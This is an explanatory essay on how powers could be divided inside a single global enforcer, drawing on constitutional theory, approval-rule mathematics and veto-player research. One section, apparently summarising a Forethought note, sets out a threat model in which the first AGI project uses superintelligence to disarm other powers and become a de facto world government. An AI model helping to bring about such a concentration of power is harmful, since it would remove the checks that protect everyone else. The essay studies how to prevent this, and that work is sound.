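# Separation of powers inside a single global enforcer

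## What a single enforcer is and what dividing it means

A single enforcer is a body that alone can enforce its rules everywhere and that no outside power can resist. No such body exists, but some plans for a stable world after advanced artificial intelligence, or for a world free of certain weapons, would create one and limit it to enforcing a few rules. Keeping it to those rules would be hard, because a body strong enough to stop any government from building a forbidden weapon could also use its power for other things. Since no outside power can resist it, any check on it must come from inside.

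Constitutional writers have worked for centuries on how the parts of a government might restrain one another, but they wrote about states that have neighbours, not about a single global enforcer.

### Singletons and narrower enforcers

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrows the term "singleton" from set theory for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Bostrom leaves open who decides and how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to keep once enough others keep it and can enforce it.

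A singleton can also be divided internally. Bostrom allows for it to contain a great variety of independent agents, each with its own goals, as in a liberal democracy. If an assembly, a court and a police service each have a say, the highest agency is the whole arrangement, including the procedure for settling their disputes.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is attractive because it can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and dangerous because if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

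The single enforcer is narrower than a full singleton. It can defeat any threat to its own position, but under its founding rules it has no general control, so it levies no taxes and draws no borders. These limits are legal, and a body that nobody can resist could disregard them and become a singleton in the full sense.

### How an AI project could become one

Founders might create a single enforcer by treaty. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe another route in *AGI and World Government*, a short note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. The first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do) might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

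Suppose that the builders can make an AI pursue the aims they give it. Someone then has to choose those aims, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve amendments. The board would control this AI and the project's later systems. Now suppose that AI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. The project could then automate nearly all of the economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building anything comparable. Other states would have to act before that point, since afterwards the project would hand power back only if it chose to.

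How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays that fast, how well the project can manage without outside suppliers, and who runs it. A company is the least likely candidate, because its government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. A government has no such overseer, but other countries could threaten war or withhold components for making advanced chips until it gave them the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Those threats are weaker against a consortium of governments, because it may contain the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer adversaries outside.

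MacAskill and Hadshar claim little certainty. They call their list of feats speculative and their advice on governance weakly held, and they say only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. They also describe other possible outcomes, such as one in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up and existing governments cope well. Their note is a work in progress, and its argument requires several uncertain conditions to hold at once.

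They prefer a multilateral project because, if one member government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But outsiders are least able to stop this kind of project, and as additional powerful states join, restraint has to come increasingly from within. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively supports such a project but lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitating.

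### Tasks, people and force

A common remedy is to ask for checks and balances, as *How to make the future better* does for any national project to build superintelligence. People use the phrase loosely. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes several principles that usually share one name, and a government can follow one of them while neglecting the rest. Separation of powers, strictly, means that different bodies make rules, carry them out and judge cases under them. Checks and balances are powers that let one body block, review or remove another, such as a veto, which stops an action that others have approved. Waldron adds a general principle against concentrating too much power of any kind in one person or body.

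An enforcer exists to compel obedience, so it helps to ask whether its founders have divided its tasks, its officeholders, or its force (the people, weapons or machines it uses to compel obedience).

The classic case for dividing tasks comes from Montesquieu (1748), in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*. He observed that people with power tend to push it as far as it will go, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". He argued that people who both make and carry out laws may pass tyrannical laws in order to apply them tyrannically. A judge who also makes law has arbitrary control over life and liberty, and a judge who also holds executive power may behave like an oppressor.

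Montesquieu wanted the branches to restrain each other as well as perform separate tasks. He gave the executive a veto over legislation, since otherwise the legislature would strip it of its powers. The legislature could examine how the executive had applied the laws and punish its ministers, but it could not stop the executive in the act. In *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, the constitutional historian M.J.C. Vile (1998) points out that the judges in this scheme neither check the other branches nor need checking, because they only pronounce what the law already says. Another chapter of the same book, *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* (Vile, 1998), explains why vetoes were wanted. Under what Vile calls the "pure doctrine", each branch has its own function and its own staff, and the mere existence of the others keeps it in bounds. The doctrine provides no way to restrain a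 branch that encroaches on the others anyway.

A government can also divide tasks among bodies whose members come from the same group. Montesquieu's example was Venice, where the great council legislated, the pregadi governed and the quarantia judged. The magistrates in all three were drawn from the same body of nobles, so their powers were "almost one and the same". He still saw some value in the arrangement, because the nobles did not always want the same thing and the tribunals tempered one another a little. One reason to expect this, which Vile gives, is that separate offices develop their own procedures, traditions and professional pride, even when their members overlap.

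A one-party state can divide its tasks without dividing its personnel or its control of force. Its assembly, ministries and courts may have distinct duties on paper, while the party fills the posts in each and commands the army. Vile describes the totalitarian ideal in similar terms, with every part of the state machine an extension of the party.

Early writers already disagreed about how to control the army. Montesquieu wanted it under the executive because he thought soldiers despise a senate and take its members for cowards. For safety, he relied on citizen soldiers who enlist for a year and have property to lose, or on a legislature that can disband the troops whenever it likes. Where an army had depended on an assembly and military rule had not followed, he thought this was because the army was divided into several parts, each attached to its own province. Half a century earlier, John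 Locke had feared such division. Waldron quotes his warning that a force under different commands would be "apt some time or other to cause disorder and ruin". Both may have been right, since two armed services can restrain each other or fight each other. Whoever designs a single enforcer needs a reason to expect one outcome rather than the other.

### When no outside power exists

Bostrom lists several ways the existence of other states can check a state that goes wrong. Competitors may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. Inventions made elsewhere filter in, and better-run societies give reformers and rebels a model. He writes that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might also let it prevent challenges from inside, perhaps permanently.

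Outside enemies also protect citizens by making rulers depend on them for defense. Montesquieu describes the decemvirs, ten men to whom early Rome gave all three powers so that they could write down its laws. They ruled as tyrants until a public outrage brought them down. Yet throughout their rule, he notes, they needed the courage of the citizens they oppressed to defend them against enemies abroad. A single enforcer has no such enemies, and if its force is made up of machines, it may need few citizens.

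Bostrom lists mechanisms but does not estimate how much each contributes, so his list does not show that internal checks must fail without them. A narrow enforcer would also keep more of these mechanisms than a full singleton would. If it leaves states in place, people can still move from a bad one to a better one, and ideas can still spread. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies for this reason. But nobody could move beyond the enforcer's reach, and no outside army could rescue the people it protects if it turned on them.

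Outsiders have most of their leverage before the enforcer exists, while they can still refuse to sign. MacAskill and Hadshar want the founding arrangement of an AGI project to run for a fixed number of years and then be renegotiated, as happened with Intelsat, an international satellite consortium. That would be wise with any untried constitution. But once the project has no equal in power, an expiry date helps only if someone inside can enforce it.

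### One order through the example authority

An imaginary body, here called the example authority, helps show where such a restraint would act. Its charter allows it only to inspect suspected programmes for prohibited weapons and disable those it finds. It has three branches: an assembly that makes the rules, a service that controls the force, and a court that reviews their actions. Each branch has its own task, its own members and some power to block the others. People staff the authority, whereas *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a peacekeeping superintelligence for a similar job.

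Suppose the assembly bans the production of a certain engineered virus above laboratory quantities. The ban names no country and covers laboratories in the members' own states. A year later, inspectors from the service find nine suspicious vessels at a plant whose owner says it makes vaccines. The service drafts an order naming the site, the vessels and the date by which it will destroy them. Before the service may act, the court hears the owner and considers whether the charter allows the rule, whether the facts fall under it, and whether the order would destroy more than necessary. The judges find that the evidence covers only four of the vessels and limit the order to those. The service disables the four and reports to the assembly, which may question its officers, amend the rule or withhold next year's money.

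Some of the protection comes from the sequence of steps, which Waldron calls articulated governance. Before officials act against a particular person, someone must have laid down a general rule, and someone else must have judged that the person's conduct falls under it. Locke gave a reason to keep the assembly out of the later steps. Lawmakers who have to live under their own laws have a reason to make them bearable, but they lose it if they can also shift the burden onto others. If members of the assembly chose the sites, they could ban the virus but spare the plants at home. Waldron admits that the safeguard is imperfect, since a fanatic may accept the burden of his own oppressive law.

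The example authority's charter divides the tasks among three branches and bars anyone from sitting in two of them. But the same few governments may appoint the members of all three, and the founders can only hope that officials will defend their own branch's powers, as James Madison expected American officials to do. The charter does not divide the force, so when the court cuts an order from nine vessels to four, the service is still physically able to destroy all nine.

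### Collusion and absorption

Collusion means that branches that are supposed to check one another work together for their own ends. For example, the governments behind the appointments might want to eliminate a competitor's vaccine industry. The service overstates its evidence, the judges approve the order, and the assembly asks no questions. The enforcer then destroys a vaccine plant, even though each body has done its part in the proper sequence.

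*Thoughts on AGI and World Government*, a version of MacAskill and Hadshar's note with its footnotes, uses a small model to show how much requiring several independent leaders to take part could reduce the risk of autocracy. It puts the chance that a democratic leader would try to make the project autocratic at 20%, purely for illustration. If n leaders would all have to take part, the chance falls to 0.2^n, or 0.16% with four leaders. This assumes that each leader's decision is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a crisis, and that each leader's chance of trying is 80% in a crisis and about 16.8% otherwise. The chance that all four try is then 0.05 × 0.8^4 + 0.95 × 0.168^4, or about 2.1%. That is about thirteen times higher, even though each leader's overall chance is still 20%. The calculation also leaves out bargaining, by which an ambitious leader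 could win over the rest.

Absorption occurs when one branch takes over the powers of the others, in law or in practice. It can begin with reasonable requests. The service asks to act first in urgent cases and seek the court's approval afterwards. Then it asks to write the technical list of what counts as a prohibited programme, since its scientists know the subject best. Before long it is both making the rule and applying it, and the judges review its actions only after the equipment has been destroyed. The assembly and the court still meet, but to resist they would have to combine against the service, which is hard because their founders kept them apart for fear of collusion. The service can also expand the list. Much of the equipment for making a virus also makes medicines, so the branch that decides what counts as a weapon can extend its control over a good part of industry without asking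 for any new power.

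## How many approvals an action should need

Even branches that neither collude nor take over one another's powers will make mistakes. In the example authority, honest judges may trust poor evidence and approve the destruction of a harmless vaccine plant, or they may refuse an order against a real weapons site. A check can therefore err by letting an abusive action through or by blocking a needed one. If the charter requires more branches to agree, fewer abuses get through, but more needed actions are blocked.

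### Approvals in series and in parallel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging reviewers who judge business projects and sometimes make mistakes. In series, a project reaches the second reviewer only if the first approves it, and it goes ahead only if both approve. In parallel, a project that one reviewer rejects can still go to the other, so one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz had in mind the contrast between a bureaucracy and a market, where an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another.

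Suppose each of n reviewers approves a certain kind of proposal with probability p, independently of the others. If all must approve (a series arrangement), the proposal passes with probability p^n. If one approval is enough (a parallel arrangement), it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The parallel arrangement therefore approves more proposals than the series one, both good and bad.

Many rules lie between these two. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula for a committee of n members in which at least k must approve. The chance of approval is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

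Suppose the assembly, the service and the court each independently approve 90% of needed actions and 10% of abuses. If an action needs two of the three approvals, an abuse can get exactly two in three ways, with a total probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. It gets all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The rule therefore allows 2.8% of abuses. It also blocks 2.8% of needed actions, because each body is as likely to reject a needed action as to approve an abuse.

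| Rule | Abuses approved | Needed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one suffices | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Adding vetoes stops more abuses but also blocks more needed actions, which founders who fear tyranny may overlook. Requiring all five of five branches to approve would let through only one abuse in 100,000, but it would block 41% of needed actions (1 − 0.9^5). Requiring four of the five is better. It would let through about 0.05% of abuses and block 8.1% of needed actions, so it beats unanimity among three branches on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz find more generally that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals rises, but by less than the number of members added.

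In principle, founders could keep adding branches until errors almost vanished. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this to a theorem by Moore and Shannon, which shows that unreliable components can form a completely reliable system. But this would require infinitely many components, and so an infinite cost.

### What an abuse costs

To choose between the rules, founders also need to know how often proposals are abusive and how much each error costs. Suppose that nine proposals in ten are needed. Let A be the cost of an abuse and B the cost of blocking a needed action. The average loss per proposal is then:

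- under unanimity, 0.9 × 0.271 × B + 0.1 × 0.001 × A = 0.2439B + 0.0001A
- under two of three, 0.9 × 0.028 × B + 0.1 × 0.028 × A = 0.0252B + 0.0028A

Unanimity does less harm when 0.2187B is less than 0.0027A, that is, when an abuse does more than 81 times as much harm as a blocked action.

A shorter calculation gives the same number. The two rules give different answers only when exactly two branches approve. This happens to 24.3% of needed actions and 2.7% of abuses, a ratio of nine to one. Needed actions are also nine times as common as abuses, so a proposal with exactly two approvals is 81 times as likely to be needed as abusive. Blocking it makes sense only if an abuse is more than 81 times as bad as blocking a needed action. By the same method, letting any one branch approve is better than requiring two of three only if an abuse does less harm than blocking a needed action.

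If half of all proposals were abusive, the break-even ratio between unanimity and two of three would fall from 81 to 9. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee facing worse proposals should require more approvals. Founders cannot know the share of abusive proposals in advance, and it may depend on the rule they choose, since a service that expects refusals may stop proposing doubtful actions.

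A branch's error rates may also change with the approval rule. In one version of Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers see imperfect evidence and decide how strong it must be before they approve. Reviewers in series set a lower bar than reviewers in parallel, because each knows that the other will also check. Suppose that under unanimity each branch of the example authority lowered its bar until it approved 20% of abuses and blocked only 5% of needed actions. Then 0.8% of abuses would pass, eight times the figure in the table, while the share of needed actions blocked would fall to 14.3%. The 1988 paper describes conditions under which reviewers would not adjust, such as when each receives a yes-or-no signal that is usually right, but a judge reading a long intelligence file has more room to adjust.

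An older argument against unanimity does not depend on mistakes. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe how the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision depend on the share of the group that must agree. They see this time and bargaining as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. The filter model provides another, because unanimity among honest branches would block more than a quarter of needed actions even if agreement took no time or bargaining.

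### When doing nothing is dangerous

A veto protects people only where doing nothing is safe. If the court wrongly blocks an order against a vaccine plant with a hidden weapons line, it could allow an epidemic, which may do more harm than wrongly destroying a few vessels. The ratio would then be far below 81. But if the proposed action would let the service disarm the assembly's guards, the ratio could be far above 81.

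How the charter frames the question also affects what counts as doing nothing. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a project can either wait for approval or go ahead unless reviewers veto it. Requiring two reviewers to agree on a veto makes the project easier to carry out, because one favourable reviewer is then enough, just as in the parallel arrangement.

For example, suppose the service has posted guards at a factory and keeping them there has become an abuse. Under one possible charter, the guards stay until all three branches order them out. If each branch independently recognises the abuse 90% of the time, the guards wrongly stay in 27.1% of such cases. Under another charter, the guards leave after sixty days unless all three branches renew the order, so they wrongly stay in only 0.1% of cases. Both charters require three approvals, but under the first a single branch can keep an abuse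 going.

Political scientists have studied this effect in ordinary governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), George Tsebelis defines a "veto player" as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Policy can change only to an alternative that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of such alternatives but never enlarge it, and the set tends to be smaller when the players' views are further apart.

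The number of formal vetoes can therefore overstate how much an authority is restrained. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), a veto player whose views lie between those of two others adds no restraint, because it will accept any change that both of them accept. Tsebelis's example is the French president, whose power to refuse government decrees matters only when he and the parliamentary majority come from opposing camps. If the views of the example authority's judges always lay between those of the assembly and the service, requiring the judges' signature would block nothing that the other two both wanted.

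Vetoes preserve bad policies as readily as good ones. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's study of budget deficits in rich countries, which found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget patterns. Italy had high debt and continued to run high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and continued to run low ones. Countries with single-party governments changed their patterns more easily. These countries differ in many other ways, but the findings fit the theory better than the rival view that many veto players cause high deficits everywhere.

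Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgement, whereas Tsebelis's players want different things. This difference affects how long a deadlock lasts, because a court that has misread the evidence may approve the order when the service comes back with a better file, but one that dislikes the policy will refuse again.

When deadlock persists, someone else may make the decision. Tsebelis argues that judges and bureaucrats have more freedom when lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them. He points to the European Court of Justice, which pushed European integration forward while legislation needed the consent of every member government, and whose role declined after qualified majorities replaced unanimity in the mid-1980s. In the example authority, the service is best placed to fill such a gap because it controls the force and can act without an order.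 If the assembly can never agree on a rule, the service may follow one of its own, so too many vetoes could contribute to the absorption that founders meant them to prevent.

### Thresholds for different actions

Founders can require different numbers of approvals for different kinds of action. Tsebelis describes how governments vary the number of veto players, the actors who must agree to a change in policy, from one area to another. In the United States, ordinary laws need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, but an independent agency sets monetary policy. Scandinavian countries settle pay through bargaining among employers, unions and government, which adds veto players where people want stability.

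For the example authority, the obvious approach is to set separate approval rules for inspecting a site, seizing equipment and destroying it. A needless inspection wastes some time and exposes some trade secrets, while a missed one may leave a weapon undiscovered, so any one branch could order an inspection. A seizure does more harm, but the authority can reverse it, so approval by two of the three branches suits it. Destruction is permanent, so the charter could require all three to approve it.

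Taking the steps in this order also removes much of the danger of inaction. Once the service has sealed a suspicious vessel, nobody can use it to grow a virus, so the branches can safely disagree about whether to destroy it. Requiring unanimity is therefore most useful at this point. It is less useful against a threat that the service cannot seal off, such as a finished weapon already on its way to a target, where the harm from delay becomes the main concern.

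The easier steps also need limits. Sealing a vaccine plant for two years can ruin the company as surely as destroying its equipment, so seizures should expire unless two branches renew them. The service should not decide alone which category an action belongs to, or it could dismantle a plant and call that a seizure. It could also get around the thresholds by repeating requests. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, no reviewer judges the same project twice. If the service could submit the same abusive seizure ten times and the branches judged it afresh each time, it would have about a 25% chance of getting approval at least once under a two-of-three rule. Banning resubmission without new evidence would remove most of that risk.

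Empty seats also change the thresholds. Tsebelis notes that when a rule requires a majority of all members of the European Parliament, and a quarter of them are absent, a proposal needs two thirds of those present. In the example authority, if the court has no judges and the charter still requires two approvals, both remaining branches must agree, and the share of needed actions that are blocked rises from 2.8% to 19%. Whoever can delay the appointment of judges can therefore, without amending the charter, make the authority much less able to act.

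### Independent errors and honest branches

The low figure for abuses under unanimity depends on the branches erring independently, and MacAskill and Hadshar's figure for four ambitious leaders also depended on independence. If all three branches relied on the same faulty intelligence and erred on exactly the same cases, requiring unanimity would let through 10% of abuses, the same share as a single branch.

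The calculation also assumes that every branch is honestly trying to tell needed actions from abuses. In the example authority, the service drafts the orders, so its signature is no safeguard against an abuse it proposes on purpose. The assembly and the court would then let through 1% of these abuses under unanimity, ten times the figure in the table, and 19% under a two-of-three rule. If the service also won over the judges, the two-of-three rule would approve every abuse they agreed on, and unanimity would stop only those that the assembly noticed.

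## Why a branch would defend its own powers

A veto protects nobody if its holder is unwilling to use it. The judges of the example authority can refuse an order, but they may lose friends, money or their next job by doing so, and the people a refusal protects may live on another continent. Founders can write the veto into the charter, but they also need some reason to think the judges will want to use it.

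### Madison's argument

In *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison looked for a reason a branch would defend its own powers. Numbers 47 to 51, published in early 1788, deal with keeping the branches separate. Critics had complained that the draft mixed the branches' powers. Madison replied in number 47 that Montesquieu had objected only to one branch holding the whole power of another, and that some overlap was compatible with liberty.

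In Federalist No. 48, Madison argued that written boundaries between the branches, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Some state constitutions already declared the powers separate, but the legislatures had taken over executive and judicial business anyway.

Thomas Jefferson had proposed letting the public correct breaches of the constitution through a convention that any two of the three branches could call. Madison objected in Federalist No. 49 that two branches might combine against the third, and that frequent appeals to the public would deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. He also thought legislators would tend to dominate the convention and so judge their own conduct. He opposed reviews at fixed intervals too, citing Pennsylvania's review of 1783 and 1784, in which some of the reviewers had recently served in the branches under review.

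Madison argued in *Federalist 51* that the main safeguard against power concentrating in one branch lies in the internal arrangement of the government. The people who run each branch need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers such as a veto. The motive is ambition, which "must be made to counteract ambition." Madison wanted to tie each official's own interest to the rights of the office, so that anyone who attacks the office also threatens the interests of the person who holds it.

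Two rules help make each branch independent enough to defend its own powers. First, the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose all three branches through separate channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of owing their post to whoever appointed them. Second, no branch should control another's pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

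Madison thought it was impossible to protect every branch equally, because the legislature necessarily dominates a republic. He would therefore split the legislature into two houses elected in different ways, and strengthen the executive. But he doubted that an absolute veto would work, since a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. In the example authority, the service is the dominant branch, so by his reasoning the founders should split it and strengthen the assembly and the court.

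Independent appointment and pay remove some of the reasons officials have for giving in to another branch, but do not by themselves give them a reason to resist. A judge with a secure salary can approve every order and still be paid. Whether a branch defends its powers therefore depends largely on whether its officials care about those powers.

### What officials gain from a strong branch

In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson doubted that a branch would defend its own powers. He argued that officials have many interests, few of which depend closely on the size or wealth of the institution they work in.

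Members of a branch may have little personal incentive to defend its powers. In the American House of Representatives, for example, a member who spends a year defending the House's powers bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with 434 colleagues and all future members. Voters may never notice the effort. Spending that year on a popular cause, or on helping a president of the same party, could do more for the member's career.

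Appointed officials seem to have more to gain, though not necessarily in salary. Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* reports that research casts doubt on the idea that officials earn much more when their agency grows, but suggests that they gain status and better job offers from outside. The hope of an outside job could also work against the agency. An inspector who wants a post at a vaccine company wants the authority to be important, but may not want to offend that company.

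In some cases the office does seem to have shaped the person. Under President George W. Bush, Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme that they believed exceeded the law. Bush had appointed both men, so they had reasons of party and gratitude to approve it, but the Justice Department's legal standards and their own reputations as lawyers gave them reasons to refuse.

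Congress has sometimes strengthened itself as an institution too. In 1946 it cut the number of committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, and gave the remaining committees clearer areas of work, which made Congress better at overseeing the executive. No party or faction had an obvious stake in this. But the example is eighty years old, and comparable later ones are hard to find.

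Judges are perhaps the most closely tied to their branch. A judge who expects to stay on the same court until retirement has no next job to protect and little standing apart from the court's. Founders could put the example authority's judges in the same position by appointing them for a single long term and barring them from later work for its member governments. An assembly delegate on loan from a foreign ministry for three years has a much weaker tie, because the ministry decides the delegate's next job.

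Loyalty to an office can also produce the encroachments that Madison wanted it to resist. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney claimed wide powers over detention and surveillance under the Constitution itself. Their party controlled both houses of Congress for much of that period and would probably have passed laws allowing many of the same policies. But they also wanted to strengthen the presidency, and asking Congress would have defeated that part of their purpose. Madison's scheme needs ambition on both sides, roughly in proportion to the danger of encroachment. In the example authority, a service with long careers and a strong sense of mission might defend its powers fiercely, while part-time delegates in the assembly barely defended theirs.

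### When two bodies discipline each other

Even ambitious branches may gain more by sharing power than by fighting over it. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) treat constitutions as incomplete contracts, which leave officials room for abuse that elections do not fully remove. They find that separating the executive from the legislature helps, but only with appropriate checks and balances. The two bodies must have opposed interests, and policy must require the agreement of both.

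A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the authority keeps an emergency reserve of 100 million dollars, controlled by one official, and the public can punish theft only by dismissing the thief. If the official empties the reserve, he gets 100 million at once but loses all his pay, starting with this year's. If he leaves it alone, he receives r million a year for as long as he likes. Suppose he values a dollar a year from now at 80 cents today. His pay is then worth r + 0.8r + 0.64r + ... = 5r million. He stays honest only if 5r is at least 100, so the public must pay him at least 20 million a year.

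If two officials divide the job but either can empty the reserve alone, each is as tempted as the single official was. Each therefore needs 20 million, so the public pays 40 million in all and is worse off than it was with one official.

Requiring both signatures brings the cost back down, but only to 20 million, because the officials can agree to steal the 100 million and divide it. To prevent that, their combined pay must be worth at least 100 million to them, just as a single official's pay had to be. The second official therefore gives the public no extra protection.

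Finally, suppose one official decides how much money leaves the reserve and the other decides who receives it. The second would gladly take everything but cannot touch the reserve without the first. The first knows that the second can keep all the money once it is released, because no court will enforce a promise to share stolen money. The first therefore gains nothing by releasing it, and even modest pay makes refusing worthwhile. As a result, the amount the public pays falls to almost nothing.

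This last arrangement offers protection because the two officials would quarrel over the proceeds. If they trusted each other, or could punish a broken promise, they could share the money and the cost would go back to 20 million. Persson and colleagues also found that separation with appropriate checks helps voters get information, which makes sense if each body has something to gain by exposing the other.

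For the example authority, this suggests dividing a power so that each branch would distrust the other's use of it. A service that both decides which plants to seize and profits from selling their equipment has a reason to seize too many. Sending the proceeds to the plants' home states removes that reason, but an assembly dominated by those states may then have a reason to want too many seizures.

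### Limits that a ruler finds it worth keeping

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asked more generally why powerful officials would keep to constitutional rules that stand in the way of what they want now. Nothing physically binds a political community to its constitution, although writers often compare constitutions to the ropes that kept Ulysses from following the Sirens. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replied that part of the explanation may be moral, because people can feel obliged to accept the community's judgement of the public good. Such a feeling would help founders, but they cannot count on every future commander to share it.

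Rulers may also keep the rules because other people would act together against them if they did not. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) modelled the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on government last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that it is in officials' own interest to respect them.

Suppose a ruler wrongs one of two groups, A, by seizing its property. The groups can stop him only if both resist. Say A loses 3 if the seizure stands, and B loses 2 because a ruler who gets away with this may turn on B next. Resisting lowers a group's result by 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

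| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −4, −2 |
| A gives in | −3, −3 | −3, −2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither group would want to change on its own. Both groups resisting is an equilibrium, because A would get −3 instead of −1 if only A gave in, and B would get −2 instead of −1 if only B did. Both groups giving in is another, because a group that resisted alone would stop nothing and end up worse off. (In a third, unstable equilibrium, each group chooses at random.) Both groups prefer the first equilibrium, but they can remain stuck in the second as long as each expects the other to give in.

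If B thinks that A will resist with probability q, B's average payoff is −1 − 2(1 − q) from resisting and −2 from giving in. B should therefore resist when q is at least 1/2. A has more at stake, so it should resist when it thinks the probability that B will resist is at least 1/3.

A written limit can supply this confidence. If the constitution merely forbids "unreasonable" seizures, A may see an outrage where B sees a hard case, and each will doubt what the other will do. If it forbids any seizure without a published court order, both can see at once whether the ruler has broken the rule, and each knows that the other can see it. A ruler who expects both groups to resist has no reason to break it. The "parchment" that Madison distrusted can therefore be useful, provided that people are willing and able to act on it.

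*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) makes the same case for writing limits down, but it describes the citizens' choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which giving in is best whatever others do. That fits a large crowd, where a person can stay at home and still enjoy the freedom that others win. The table instead shows a coordination problem, because success requires both groups. A clear rule can solve a coordination problem, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires some reward for joining in or some penalty for staying away.

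The ruler can break this arrangement by offering B part of what he takes from A. With the numbers above, any bribe worth more than 1 makes giving in better for B, even if B is sure that A will resist. A then has no reason to resist alone. Since the ruler took 3 from A, he can pay B slightly more than 1 and keep nearly 2. B would refuse only if it expected a greater danger to itself later, or some punishment from A. Weingast emphasises such asymmetries between citizens, which make it hard for them to agree on resistance without something to coordinate it.

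### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues also studied how long constitutions survive. They tried to record every new, interim or restored constitution in every independent state from 1789 to 2006, and counted 792 constitutional systems. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended another 82, while 192 were still in force.

The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended within 18 years, and about 7% lasted less than two. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, puts the halfway point at 19 years. Constitutions lasted longest in Western Europe and the rich countries, at around 32 years, and shortest in Africa, at about ten. The average was 21 years up to the First World War and only 12 since.

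The main danger, in their account, is an ambitious executive who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader first decides whether to break the limits, and if so, whether to adapt the constitution, by amendment or a friendly court ruling, or discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution, for example, barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued one that suited him better.

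Their statistical model compares the yearly risk that a constitution would end under different conditions. A coup roughly doubled the risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Where a court could review laws against the constitution, the risk was about 43% lower. Approval by referendum or by an elected convention lowered the risk in democracies but not in dictatorships, where such votes confer little legitimacy. An easily amended constitution had a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, against 13% for one that was hard to amend.

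The study measures whether a constitution remains in force, which can happen even when a ruler ignores or rewrites it, so its figures are not a guide to keeping power in check. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again, and the study counts their constitutions as survivors. Elkins and colleagues include judicial review for a similar reason, because judges can reinterpret a text to fit new conditions. If the service could easily amend its charter, the charter might last a century but no longer restrain anyone by the end.

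A single enforcer would escape some of the usual dangers to a constitution. It could not lose a war to a foreign power, and it would have no neighbours whose new constitutions might inspire it to replace its own, a risk that Elkins and colleagues found to be modest. But it could still suffer a coup, most easily by the branch that already controlled its force.

### Who could resist a single enforcer

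The example authority could meet most of Madison's conditions on paper. Different bodies could choose the members of each branch, and a protected fund could pay the judges. Its size should also help. Madison argued that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that an unjust majority is hard to assemble, although he added that the society must stay within a "practicable sphere". A global authority would cover the widest possible variety of interests. But if a dozen governments make all the appointments, an unjust coalition need only win over those governments, however varied their citizens are.

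Madison's other protection is harder to reproduce under a single global enforcer. He called the American system a "double security" because the people divide power between the states and the federal government, and each government then divides its share among branches. The two levels of government restrain each other. Member states could still pass laws, publish complaints and refuse to renew their delegates, but they could not stop the enforcer by force.

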